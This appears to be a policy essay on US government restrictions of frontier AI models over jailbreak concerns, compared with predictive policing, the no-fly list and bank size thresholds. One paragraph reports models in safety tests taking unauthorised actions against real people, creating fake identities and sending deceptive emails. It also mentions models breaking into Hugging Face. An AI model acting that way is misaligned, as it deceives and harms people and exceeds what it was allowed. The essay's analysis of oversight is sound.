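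Officials have good reasons to keep part of the process secret. A cyber benchmark may include unpatched software flaws or techniques that the NSA uses itself, and publishing them would help attackers. A developer that knew the test questions could also train its model to fail them. Officials also need to act quickly, because an attacker could do harm within hours of getting access to a dangerous model. Lutnick's letter came three days after Fable's launch, while making a public rule can take months.

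These arguments support hiding the questions much better than hiding everything else. An attacker learns nothing useful from the name of the official who decides, the number of days a review may take or the conditions for lifting a restriction. ARI (2026) and 27 other groups, from Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress, made a similar distinction in a letter to Trump on 9 September. They accepted that the government might withhold parts of the framework for national security, but asked it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

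Concern about gaming is a poor justification for withholding the framework only from those outside the process. Companies that take part will receive it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and they have the most to gain from gaming it and the best engineers to do it. The secrecy mostly affects smaller developers, who Nolan reports are worried that customers will prefer models that appear to have the government's approval. Some developers of open models do not know whether they may submit one.

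Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Developers cannot build to a standard they have not seen. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all frontier releases if the same rule applied to everyone. Developers therefore need to know how serious a jailbreak must be to trigger a recall.

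Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The government could publish a threshold on such a scale without revealing any jailbreaks, but someone other than the companies would have to check the scores.

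### Counting the cost of delay

Fable was unavailable for about 19 days. The first American users of Mythos 5 waited 14 days to get it back, and some other partners waited longer. GPT-5.6 reached the general public 13 days after its preview began. Altman said OpenAI had planned an open launch for the day the preview began, so all 13 days probably count as delay.

Anthropic described Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That number overstates the harm, because Fable had been out for only three days and the company's older models kept working. Users lost only Fable's advantage over the next best model, which matters a great deal for hard programming problems but very little for finding a recipe.

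The loss to defenders may be more serious. Security teams use these models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. OpenAI complained that the government's process kept its best tools from cyber defenders, among others. The limited preview reduced this loss, since some defenders could be among the partners. The letter of 12 June, however, cut off every Mythos 5 user at once. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unrepaired as a result.

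Shutting Fable down may have averted almost no harm from this particular jailbreak. Anthropic tested the Amazon findings on other models and reported that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, an attacker without Fable could have used another model.

Those results come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, and the government has not published its own. Officials also had a better argument than the Amazon report alone, because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking skills, so a small hole in them could be a sign of a larger one. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. However, testers had found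 no such jailbreak after thousands of hours, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Suppose that Fable's absence costs users $10 million a day, and that a dangerous hole in its safeguards would cause $20 billion of damage over a year, or about $55 million a day. Under the break-even rule, temporary withdrawal is justified if the probability of such a hole is at least 10/(10 + 55), or about 15%. This threshold is the same for a one-day withdrawal as for a 19-day one, because a longer withdrawal raises the cost and the averted harm in the same proportion.

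How long a withdrawal lasts matters because the evidence changes. Suppose officials begin with a 25% suspicion that the hole is dangerous, and five days of testing lower it to 5%. The withdrawal was justified at first and produced an expected net benefit of about $31 million. Each further day has an expected net cost of nearly $7 million, so leaving the model offline by default for another 14 days would cost about $95 million. A deadline for reconsidering the evidence would prevent most of that loss and still let the government act quickly.

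The withdrawal may also have had a lasting benefit in the new filter Anthropic trained, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though Anthropic could probably have trained it with the model online. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If the technique exposed only routine skills, as Anthropic says, the filter mostly adds false positives for Fable's users.

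Nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened between 12 June and 1 July if Fable had stayed available. Fable's record since then doesn't show whether the original version was safe, because Anthropic changed the safeguards before bringing it back. The government may have classified evidence that would settle the matter, or it may have had little beyond the Amazon report.

### Dangers outside the trigger

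The framework excludes open models, which leaves a large gap. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was among the models that found the same flaws Fable did in Anthropic's tests. Nolan reports that Washington worries most about open releases from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The exclusion makes some sense for models already released, but not for an American developer's unreleased open model.

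A test of hacking skill is also weak evidence of whether a model will hack without permission. In July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6, Nolan reports. The models created fake identities on the programming site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and turned off important safeguards. It also traced the actions to a few connected behaviours, so 19 overstates the number of separate failures. But both models had already been through government testing, and the June restrictions had focused on keeping dangerous skills from the wrong users.

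Internal use before the review is also a problem. The government reportedly asked companies to submit models that are close to release, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. The framework limits employees' access during the 30-day review, which is more than most earlier proposals did about internal use, but by then a company may have been using the model for months.

### Discretion against a published line

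The June restrictions do worse on the four tests of legitimacy than a published threshold such as California's 10^26 operations, except in one respect.

| Test | Letter to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | California's published line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Disputed | None needed for a true request | Statute |
| Criteria and reasons | Private letter, few specifics | "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source | Number and duties in the statute |
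| Burden | Worldwide shutdown | Limited preview | Mostly reports and published plans |
| Way to contest it | Negotiation or a lawsuit | Negotiation | Court, before any penalty |

The dispute about authority is over whether a foreigner who sends a question to a model and reads the answer has received an "export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user never sees the model's weights or source code. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. The firm adds that a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators doubt BIS already has it.

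Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could use its access for distillation, which would transfer some of the technology. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet BIS does not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. This argument seems stronger, though distilling a model may be much easier than reconstructing source code. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may have little reason to decide the question.

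The government has still not disclosed the evidence for its decision. The letter became public on 16 June, when Bloomberg published it. Two days later, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other available models could do the same things, whether he had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when to restore access. A company subject to a compute threshold can answer most such questions by reading the statute.

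The letter was also far broader than the danger it described. The military-intelligence rule that Commerce cited applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the licence requirement covered every foreigner. Just Security notes that BIS normally uses such private letters to stop sales to specific customers, such as Chinese chip buyers. Commerce could have exempted Anthropic's staff from the start, as it did two weeks later, and given the company a few days to build a nationality check. The staged release of GPT-5.6 was much closer to proportionate.

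Official discretion can fit a restriction to an individual model better than a compute threshold can. Fable and Mythos required the same training compute, so a threshold would treat them alike, even though safeguards made one much less dangerous to release. A statute that banned every model above 10^26 operations would be worse than anything Lutnick did. Officials have to examine the particular model before imposing a heavy restriction, which also strengthens the developer's claim to a hearing.

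Anthropic had no hearing. It received what it described as verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, then negotiated with the department that had restricted it. The June order gives companies in the voluntary process no enforceable rights either. Anthropic objected to this procedure, since it says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statute.

### Proposals for deadlines and court review

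ARI has the most detailed proposal for such a statute. Named senior officials could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release, or recall it from service. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order, and the losing side could appeal.

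Under that rule, the restriction on Fable would have ended at 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June unless the government had gone to court. Three days is too short to test a frontier model thoroughly, but long enough for an official to explain in writing why they thought the model was dangerous. The proposal's weakness is that judges may defer to classified evidence they cannot easily assess. A court could reduce this problem by appointing its own technical expert with a security clearance.

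The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to require disclosure, guarantee access to the courts and perhaps give itself the power to override a restriction. It would apply these safeguards "regardless of the authority used". Otherwise, officials could avoid a new statute by sending another export control letter.

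According to the Center, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act address parts of the problem. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led federal framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, argues that this work belongs where people can see and question it, not inside the national security agencies. Commerce could also act without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knows which technical features concern it, it could specify them in a published control, so that every developer would know the threshold.

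### The September accord

The White House has meanwhile turned to promises from the companies. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a two-page accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a board committee oversee the whole system. The controls must also address models that break into other systems unprompted, a danger that the June restrictions largely did not cover.

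The companies later agreed to dates. By 31 December they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have the board committees meet, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force overseeing the accord.

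The accord restricts no release, so a mistaken promise costs a company little more than the auditor's fee. The accord could also improve later decisions, because an auditor who already knew Fable's safeguards might have told officials within days how serious the Amazon jailbreak was. But the auditors will report to the companies' own boards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but a company that ignores it breaks no law. Commerce could still try to use the export powers it claimed in June.

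## Policing: risk lists, street stops and no-fly lists

Police and security agencies restricted people based on predictions long before governments restricted AI models, so there is some evidence of how well such predictions work. Three American examples are Chicago's list of people the police expected to be involved in shootings, New York's street stops, and the federal no-fly list. None required proof that a person had committed an offence.

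### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012 the Chicago Police Department began using statistical models to predict who would be the victim or the offender in a shooting. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the first version of the resulting Strategic Subject List for RAND, a research organisation. Each person's score had only two inputs. One was the number of people arrested with them who later became homicide victims. The other was the number of homicide victims one step further away, who had been arrested with one of the person's co-arrestees. Recent arrests counted more, and each additional link raised the score by more than the one before.

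The score therefore estimated a person's chance of being killed, not of killing someone. The police nevertheless treated the 426 people they put on the list in March 2013 as "persons of interest". Headquarters told district commanders to act on the list but gave them little guidance on how. In most districts, officers visited people on the list or approached them when they saw them. Only one of the 22 districts ran a formal programme, in which a commander and a nonprofit worker warned people of the danger they were in.

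Saunders and colleagues checked whether the city's monthly homicides fell when the police introduced the list, and compared the 426 people on it with similar people who were not. The police had refused to choose people at random, but they had left out some people with high scores, partly because each district had its own top 20. The researchers built the comparison group from 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim, weighted it to resemble the listed people in age, arrest record and risk score, and adjusted for the remaining differences. They followed both groups for a year.

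Homicides fell by about four a month after the list began, but the researchers found similar falls when they tested false starting dates up to six months earlier, so the decline had begun before the list. Being on the list had no measurable effect on a person's chance of being shot or killed. People on it were about 50% more likely to have a recorded street contact with the police. They were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this figure is based on only nine arrests among people on the list and five in the comparison group.

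The study was too small to rule out a benefit. Three of the 426 people died by homicide that year, and the estimate's margin of error runs from a 70% cut in the odds of being killed to nearly four times the odds. But the police had no good evidence that the extra attention protected anyone.

Three deaths among 426 people is a rate of 0.7%, more than 200 times the rate among Chicagoans without a criminal record. Yet the list's precision in predicting homicide victims was below 1%, and 402 of the city's 405 victims were not on it. Precision rises to 6.8% if anyone who was shot or arrested for a shooting counts as a correct prediction. When the base rate is very low, a person can be at hundreds of times the normal risk and still be very unlikely to come to harm. Similarly, an AI model could be 200 times as likely as the average model to cause a catastrophe and still almost certainly never cause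 one.

Whether 0.7% is high enough depends on what the police do with the list. Suppose a friendly home visit costs $500, including the worry it causes, and prevents a tenth of the deaths, each of which counts as a $10 million loss. The visit breaks even at a probability of 0.05%, so 0.7% would easily justify it. If being on the list instead brings surveillance and tougher prosecution, at a cost of $50,000 to an innocent person, the break-even probability is nearly 5%, even if this prevents just as many deaths.

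### From 426 people to almost 400,000

As the list grew, its use shifted towards the harsher kind of treatment. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The police scored everyone they had arrested in the four years before the calculation, whatever the offence. Later versions used age, past injuries from shootings and assaults, and arrests for violence or weapons, and one version also used drug arrests and gang affiliation. The system was meant partly to find future victims, but it produced some obvious false negatives. A gunshot victim whom the police had never arrested received no score, because only people with an arrest record had an identification number.

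Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and from 2015 some arrest reports mentioned them. Commanders could use a score as one of ten criteria for choosing people for a programme of tougher prosecution. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that police also used the scores to pick targets for raids, and that the *Chicago Sun-Times* obtained a version of the list only after a long legal battle.

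The Chicago Office of Inspector General also found that many officers misunderstood the scores. One commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but in the department's own data 16% were confirmed members. The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, whatever people did. An arrest raised a person's score even if they were later acquitted, and people on the list could face harsher charges after their next arrest.

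The police ended the programme in November 2019. The model's developers had said that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were subsequently involved in gun violence, but neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions two to five. An AI threshold could also come to be used beyond its original purpose. Legislators might choose 10^26 operations for a light reporting duty, and later officials might use it for a much heavier restriction because the number is already in the statute.

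### Enforcement that creates its own evidence

Chicago police told Saunders and colleagues that after a shooting they looked at people on the list as possible suspects. This could explain the extra arrests even if people on the list committed no more shootings than the comparison group. It would also make the list look more accurate than it was. In *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016), mathbabe had complained that the police arrested people on their list, then cited the number of arrested people who were on it as evidence that it worked.

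In an invented example, 1,000 people are on a list and 1,000 otherwise identical people are not. Fifty people in each group commit a crime. The police watch the listed group more closely, so they catch 40% of its offenders and 20% of the other group's, making 20 arrests against 10. Judging by arrests, the listed people appear twice as dangerous, although both groups commit crimes at the same rate. If arrests also raise next year's scores, the listed group will get even more attention.

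The best remedy is to check predictions against an outcome that doesn't depend on where the police look. Homicide deaths are a good choice because officials record nearly all of them. By this measure the Chicago score may have had some predictive value, since 0.7% of the people on the list were killed, compared with 0.4% of others with links to homicide victims. But only three people on the list were killed, which is too few to be confident of the difference.

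AI regulators could create the same problem. California requires incident reports only for models above its compute threshold, so after a few years the state's records may contain almost no incidents involving smaller models, and a legislator could wrongly conclude that smaller models are safe. Government testers who examine only the most capable models would also find dangerous behaviour mostly in those models.

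Regulators could reduce this bias by testing a random sample of models below the threshold. If they tested 50 and found none dangerous, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such models were dangerous, provided the tests were reliable. That is too imprecise to rule out a rare catastrophe, but much better than no data. Such testing is easier with AI than with people, because testers can run copies of a model thousands of times in an isolated environment.

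### New York's street stops

American police may briefly stop a person if they have "reasonable suspicion" of a crime, which requires specific facts but much less evidence than an arrest. They may then frisk the person if they reasonably suspect he is armed and dangerous. Scheindlin (2013), in *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al*, examined 4.4 million stops that New York police made between January 2004 and June 2012. Annual stops rose from 314,000 in 2004 to 686,000 in 2011.

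| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Stops that led to an arrest | 6% |
| Stops that led to a summons | 6% |
| Stops that led to no further action | 88% |
| Frisks that found a weapon | 1.5% |
| Stops in which police seized a gun | about 0.1% |

The 12% rate of stops leading to an arrest or summons probably overstates the trigger's precision. Some arrests were for marijuana possession or an old warrant, and many summonses were probably for minor violations such as public drinking. These outcomes don't confirm the suspicion behind the stop. The city replied that the rate understated precision, because an officer who stops someone preparing a burglary may prevent it without making an arrest. This objection is reasonable and applies to any measure of preventive action, since a success can look like a false positive. But the city offered no evidence of any such stop, and Scheindlin thought they were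 unlikely to be common enough to matter.

Officers recorded their reasons for stops by ticking boxes on a form. Between 2004 and 2009, excluding stops prompted by radio calls, they ticked "high crime area" in 55% of cases and "furtive movements" in 42%. Both were poor proxies, since stops were 22% more likely to lead to an arrest when officers had not ticked "high crime area" and 18% more likely when they had not ticked "furtive movements". These figures compare stops only with other stops, so a person who moved furtively may still have been more suspicious than an average passer-by.

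Vague criteria also made the stops hard to review. One officer testified that furtive movements could include changing direction, being fidgety or looking over one's shoulder. By 2009, officers failed to name a specific suspected crime on 36% of the forms. The "Mythos-like" standard for GPT-5.6 is undefined, so decisions based on it are also hard to review.

The errors fell unequally by race. Black people made up 23% of the city's population but 52% of those stopped, while white people made up 33% of the population and 10% of those stopped. Yet police seized weapons in 1.0% of stops of black people and 1.4% of stops of white people. The city argued that the racial mix of stops should match that of crime suspects. Scheindlin rejected this comparison because most people stopped were innocent, and there was no reason to assume that innocent people had the same racial mix as suspects.

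Scheindlin ruled in August 2013 that the city had violated the Constitution's protections against unreasonable searches and racial discrimination. She found that police had made at least 200,000 stops without reasonable suspicion and that senior officials had ignored the evidence. She ordered reforms under an independent monitor. She did not consider whether the stops reduced crime, because an unconstitutional practice is unlawful even if it works.

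A federal appeals court removed Scheindlin from the case that autumn, citing an appearance of partiality (*Amended Order re Disqualification*, 2013), but did not overturn her findings. The city dropped its appeal in 2014 under a new mayor, and the reforms went ahead.

### Crime after the stops fell

Recorded stops fell to about 23,000 in 2015, roughly 97% below the peak. Murders also fell, from 515 in 2011 to 352 in 2015, but they should have risen sharply if most of the stops had been preventing serious crime. These totals are strong evidence against stops having a large effect. They don't rule out a smaller one, because some of the drop in stops may reflect officers not filling out forms, and other causes may have been pushing murders down.

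More detailed research suggests that a minority of the stops produced most of the reduction in crime. *Do Stop, Question, and Frisk Practices Deter Crime?* (Weisburd et al., 2016) found that stops modestly reduced crime nearby for a short time, and estimated that even the peak number of stops lowered the city's crime by only about 2%. *The Effects of Local Police Surges on Crime and Arrests in New York City* (MacDonald, Fagan and Geller, 2016) found that sending more officers to high-crime areas reduced crime there. Stops based on strong evidence contributed to that reduction, but the much more numerous stops based on weak evidence added little.

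The average street stop may have been worth making even if the last few hundred thousand were not. The average can mislead in the same way about the extra AI models that a lower compute threshold would catch.

### How targeting can raise total crime

Police can increase total crime even when they act on accurate predictions. In *Against Prediction* (2007), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt pointed out that police who concentrate on one group must watch everyone else less. The targeted group may then commit fewer crimes, but others may commit more because they are less likely to be caught. Total crime rises if the increase is larger than the reduction.

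Suppose 20,000 people belong to a group in which 10% offend, and 80,000 belong to a group in which 5% do. Police initially search 5% of each group, which is 1,000 people in the first and 4,000 in the second. They then move 1,000 searches from the second group to the first, which doubles the first group's searches and cuts the second group's by a quarter.

| Crimes | Higher-risk group | Everyone else | Total |
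|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| After, if both groups respond equally | 1,600 | 4,200 | 5,800 |
| After, if everyone else responds three times as strongly | 1,800 | 4,300 | 6,100 |

In the middle row, a 10% change in searches changes offending by 2% in both groups. In the bottom row, it changes offending by 1% in the higher-risk group and 3% in the lower-risk group. The search policy is the same in both rows and finds more offenders per search than before, yet total crime falls in the middle row and rises in the bottom row. With these numbers, targeting raises total crime only if the lower-risk group responds more than twice as strongly, because the higher-risk group offends twice as often.

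Harcourt thought this condition plausible because people with few legal ways to earn a living may respond less to the risk of arrest. But researchers have rarely measured how strongly different groups respond, so his argument shows that targeting can backfire, but not how often. That possibility is still a strong objection to judging a trigger by its precision alone. Harcourt also described a "ratchet", in which targeting fills prisons with members of one group, and police then treat the prison population as evidence that they chose the right target.

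Harcourt's argument applies only partly to AI. Most AI rules add scrutiny of large developers, which previously faced little, without reducing scrutiny of small ones, so small developers have no new reason to be careless. The effect he describes becomes more likely if a government moves a fixed team of testers from many developers to a few. It could also appear if dangerous work shifts to companies below the threshold. Large developers already have reputations to protect and may change little under a new rule, while a small company that expects no inspection might spend less on security.

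### The no-fly list

The FBI's Terrorist Screening Center decides who is on the no-fly list. People on it may not board commercial flights to, from or within the United States, or through its airspace. The *Opinion and Order* (2014) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon in *Latif v. Holder* concerns 13 American citizens who believed they were on the list. One of them, Marine Corps veteran Ayman Latif, could not fly home from Egypt. He missed medical evaluations in the United States, and his disability benefits fell from $899 a month to nothing. Another, Raymond Knaeble, took 12 days to travel home from Colombia through Panama and Mexico.

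A traveller who complained to the Department of Homeland Security received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that he was on the no-fly list. The letter gave no reasons and did not say whether he could fly in future. If he went to court, the government showed the judge its evidence but told the traveller nothing. The judge decided only whether the evidence supported a reasonable suspicion, which is a low standard.

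Judge Anna Brown ruled that this procedure violated due process. Applying the three *Mathews* factors, she found that the ban was a severe loss of liberty and that the government had a compelling interest in preventing terrorism. But the risk of error was high, because people could not correct a mistake they did not know about. Court review didn't fix this, because the reviewing judge saw the same one-sided record as the officials. Brown cited the case of Rahinah Ibrahim, whom the government had put on the list by mistake in 2004. It removed her soon afterwards, but the listing kept causing her trouble, and the government did not discover the original error until 2013.

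Brown required the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list, give reasons that they could answer, and consider their evidence. She did not order it to warn people in advance or reveal classified evidence. It could provide an unclassified summary or show secret material to a lawyer with a security clearance. If it wanted to withhold even that, it had to justify doing so in each case, and a court could review the decision.

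The government introduced a new procedure in 2015 and told several plaintiffs that they were not on the list. Citizens and permanent residents who are on it can now learn which of four criteria they meet, sometimes with a summary of the evidence. They can respond in writing to the head of the Transportation Security Administration, then go to a federal appeals court. In a second *Opinion and Order* (2016), Brown found that this procedure met most of her requirements "in principle".

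In *Kashem v. Barr*, an appeals court upheld the procedure for the four remaining plaintiffs but left open whether it would be adequate in other cases (Fisher, 2019). The government had given three of them fairly detailed allegations, including weapons training in Somalia. It told the fourth only that it had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of his travel to Yemen. The ACLU (2019), the civil liberties group that represented them, said that none of the four had ever been charged with a crime and that each had been unable to fly for more than nine years. It objected that the government still withheld evidence and refused to hold a live hearing.

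A federal court in Virginia also found the old no-fly procedure inadequate in 2015, according to its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2019). In the 2019 case, the court ruled against the government's handling of the wider terrorist watchlist, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2021.

In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the government could not end a man's lawsuit merely by taking him off the no-fly list and saying it did not plan to put him back on based on the information it had. It had to show it was unlikely to repeat the conduct he challenged. The ruling may help companies in disputes like the one over Fable, where Commerce lifted its restrictions a week after a customer sued.

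### Companies have weaker claims than people

The right to notice and a chance to reply applies well to companies. Brown relied partly on cases about organisations the government had accused of supporting terrorism. In one, the Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, a charity, and took more than a year to give it a summary of the evidence. The charity sent back 1,369 pages of evidence, which the Treasury misplaced. A court ruled that the charity should have received proper notice and a prompt hearing. If an organisation suspected of financing terrorism is entitled to that, it is hard to see why an AI developer should get less. Yet Anthropic learned the factual basis for its supply chain designation only after suing.

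Claims of liberty carry over less well to companies. The people in *Latif* missed funerals and spent long periods away from their spouses and children. A company mostly loses money, which its owners can share and a court can measure more easily. The break-even rule is therefore a better guide to restrictions on companies than on people. Even a very effective street-stop policy would have to respect a person's right not to be stopped without suspicion, but a state may usually impose a costly reporting duty on a harmless company if the duty does enough good overall.

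Similarly, American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that classify people by race but usually accept economic classifications that have a rational basis. A company just above a $500 million revenue threshold can complain that the line is arbitrary, but it has not been humiliated like a person whom police repeatedly stop because of race. The company can also often change its size or spending, whereas a person cannot change their race.

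But restrictions on AI companies can also restrict people. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, for example, shut people out because of their nationality, regardless of what they had done. An individual who publishes an open model may also have a free speech claim, unlike a large company that only loses sales. Officials should count these harms separately rather than as part of a company's compliance costs.

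The argument for acting on weak evidence may be stronger for AI, because the harm could be much larger than a shooting and impossible to reverse. Officials made a similar argument for the no-fly list, and courts let them restrict people on reasonable suspicion alone. But officials who act on weaker evidence will restrict more harmless people and companies, so it becomes more important to correct mistakes. Higher stakes do not make it more dangerous to give someone an unclassified summary of the case against them.

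## Finance: size thresholds for banks and insurers

American regulators used size as a proxy for danger in banks long before anyone proposed a compute threshold for AI. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required stricter rules for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was below the new threshold, with about $212 billion in assets, when it failed in March 2023.

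### Why size stands in for danger

A bank borrows money from depositors who can withdraw it at any time, and lends or invests it for years. If too many withdraw at once, the bank must sell assets quickly, often at a loss. When a large bank does this, the price of those assets falls for every other bank that holds them. The large bank's lenders lose money too, and depositors elsewhere begin to worry about their own banks.

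Size is a good proxy for how much damage a failure would do (L in the break-even rule) but a poor one for how likely the failure is (p). A size threshold therefore puts the heaviest duties on the banks whose failure would do the most damage, including many that would never have failed. The threshold is also easy to check because banks already report their assets every quarter.

### Four categories in place of one line

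Dodd-Frank's stricter rules covered capital (funding from the owners, which absorbs losses), liquidity (cash and assets that are easy to sell), stress tests and plans for winding up a failed bank. The 2018 law let the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, decide whether to apply them to groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. A bank in that range was exempt unless the Fed acted, which is the opposite of the EU's presumption for AI models.

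The Fed did act, but with lighter rules. In 2019 it sorted groups with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories, which the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) sets out.

| Category | Which banking groups |
|---|---|
| I | Global systemically important banks |
| II | At least $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity |
| III | At least $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure |
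| IV | At least $100 billion in assets, and none of the above |

Short-term wholesale funding is money from professional lenders and large depositors, who tend to withdraw it faster than households do. A bank with $150 billion in assets can reach Category II or III through one of the measures other than total assets.

The thresholds may soon rise again. Berry reported in October that the Fed plans to raise the size at which tougher standards begin (*Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, 2026). Updating the categories could ease requirements for six banks, with Deutsche Bank's American business and American Express among the main beneficiaries (Walker, *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*, 2026). The Fed is also considering adjusting its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge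 Framework*, 2026). A bill from Senator Katie Britt would index bank thresholds by statute (Williams, *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*, 2026).

There is a good case for indexing the thresholds. The banking sector's assets grew by 37% between 2016 and 2022, so a bank that grew at the same rate would have gone from $73 billion to $100 billion and crossed the Category IV line without becoming any more important. But indexing is different from raising a threshold because banks dislike it, and the 2018 increase was fivefold.

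### Silicon Valley Bank as a test of the higher line

SVB, which served technology companies and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of some of these securities. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California closed the bank on 10 March. Two days later, federal officials guaranteed all its deposits because they feared runs at other banks. They evidently thought a bank below the $250 billion threshold could endanger the financial system, which makes SVB a strong candidate for a false negative.

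The higher thresholds affected supervision first. In July 2018 the Fed raised the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of SVB's failure estimated that this delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours at SVB fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020. When the bank moved to the large-bank programme in 2021, its supervisory team grew from about 8 people to 20.

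Several rules had also been relaxed or delayed, and the Federal Reserve estimated how SVB would have fared under the old ones.

| Rule | Before the changes | For SVB in March 2023 | Estimated effect of the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full | None | Shortfall of about $14 billion in February 2023 |
| Net stable funding ratio | Full | None | SVB would have passed |
| Losses on securities available for sale | Reduce capital | Bank may leave them out | Capital $1.9 billion lower |
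| Fed stress test | Yearly from 2020 | First one due in 2024 | Unknown |
| Company's own stress test | Twice a year | None | Might have revealed risks specific to SVB |

The old liquidity and capital rules also had a $250 billion threshold for total assets, which SVB did not reach. They would still have applied to SVB under a second indicator, because it had more than $10 billion in foreign exposure from the second quarter of 2020. The Fed adds that SVB might have kept its foreign exposure down to avoid the rules.

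The old rules probably would not have saved the bank. The liquidity coverage ratio divides a bank's easily sold assets by the cash it would expect to lose in 30 days of stress, and must be at least 100%. SVB's would have been 82.6% in February 2023. That ratio and the $14 billion shortfall imply an expected outflow of about $80 billion over a month. Depositors withdrew about half that amount on 9 March alone, and the bank expected to lose more than $100 billion the next day. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* also concludes that neither liquidity ratio was necessarily designed to catch SVB's problems.

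The capital rule would have missed most of the losses. Counting losses on securities available for sale would have cut SVB's main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still above the required 7%. Those losses were about $2.5 billion, but a later review found that losses on the whole portfolio exceeded the bank's capital, which was $13.7 billion by the main measure. Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) describes a March 2026 proposal by regulators to make Category III and IV banks count such losses again. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* says the proposal covers "certain securities", so it may still miss many of the losses.

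The Fed's stress test might not have helped either. Its severe scenario for 2022 assumed very low interest rates, whereas SVB lost money because rates rose.

The better argument for the old rules is that they might have changed SVB's behavior years earlier. The bank would have had to hold more liquid assets and publish its liquidity ratio every quarter, and its investors might have objected to its strategy before a run was possible. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* accepts that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but concludes that they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

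### Was it the threshold or the supervisors?

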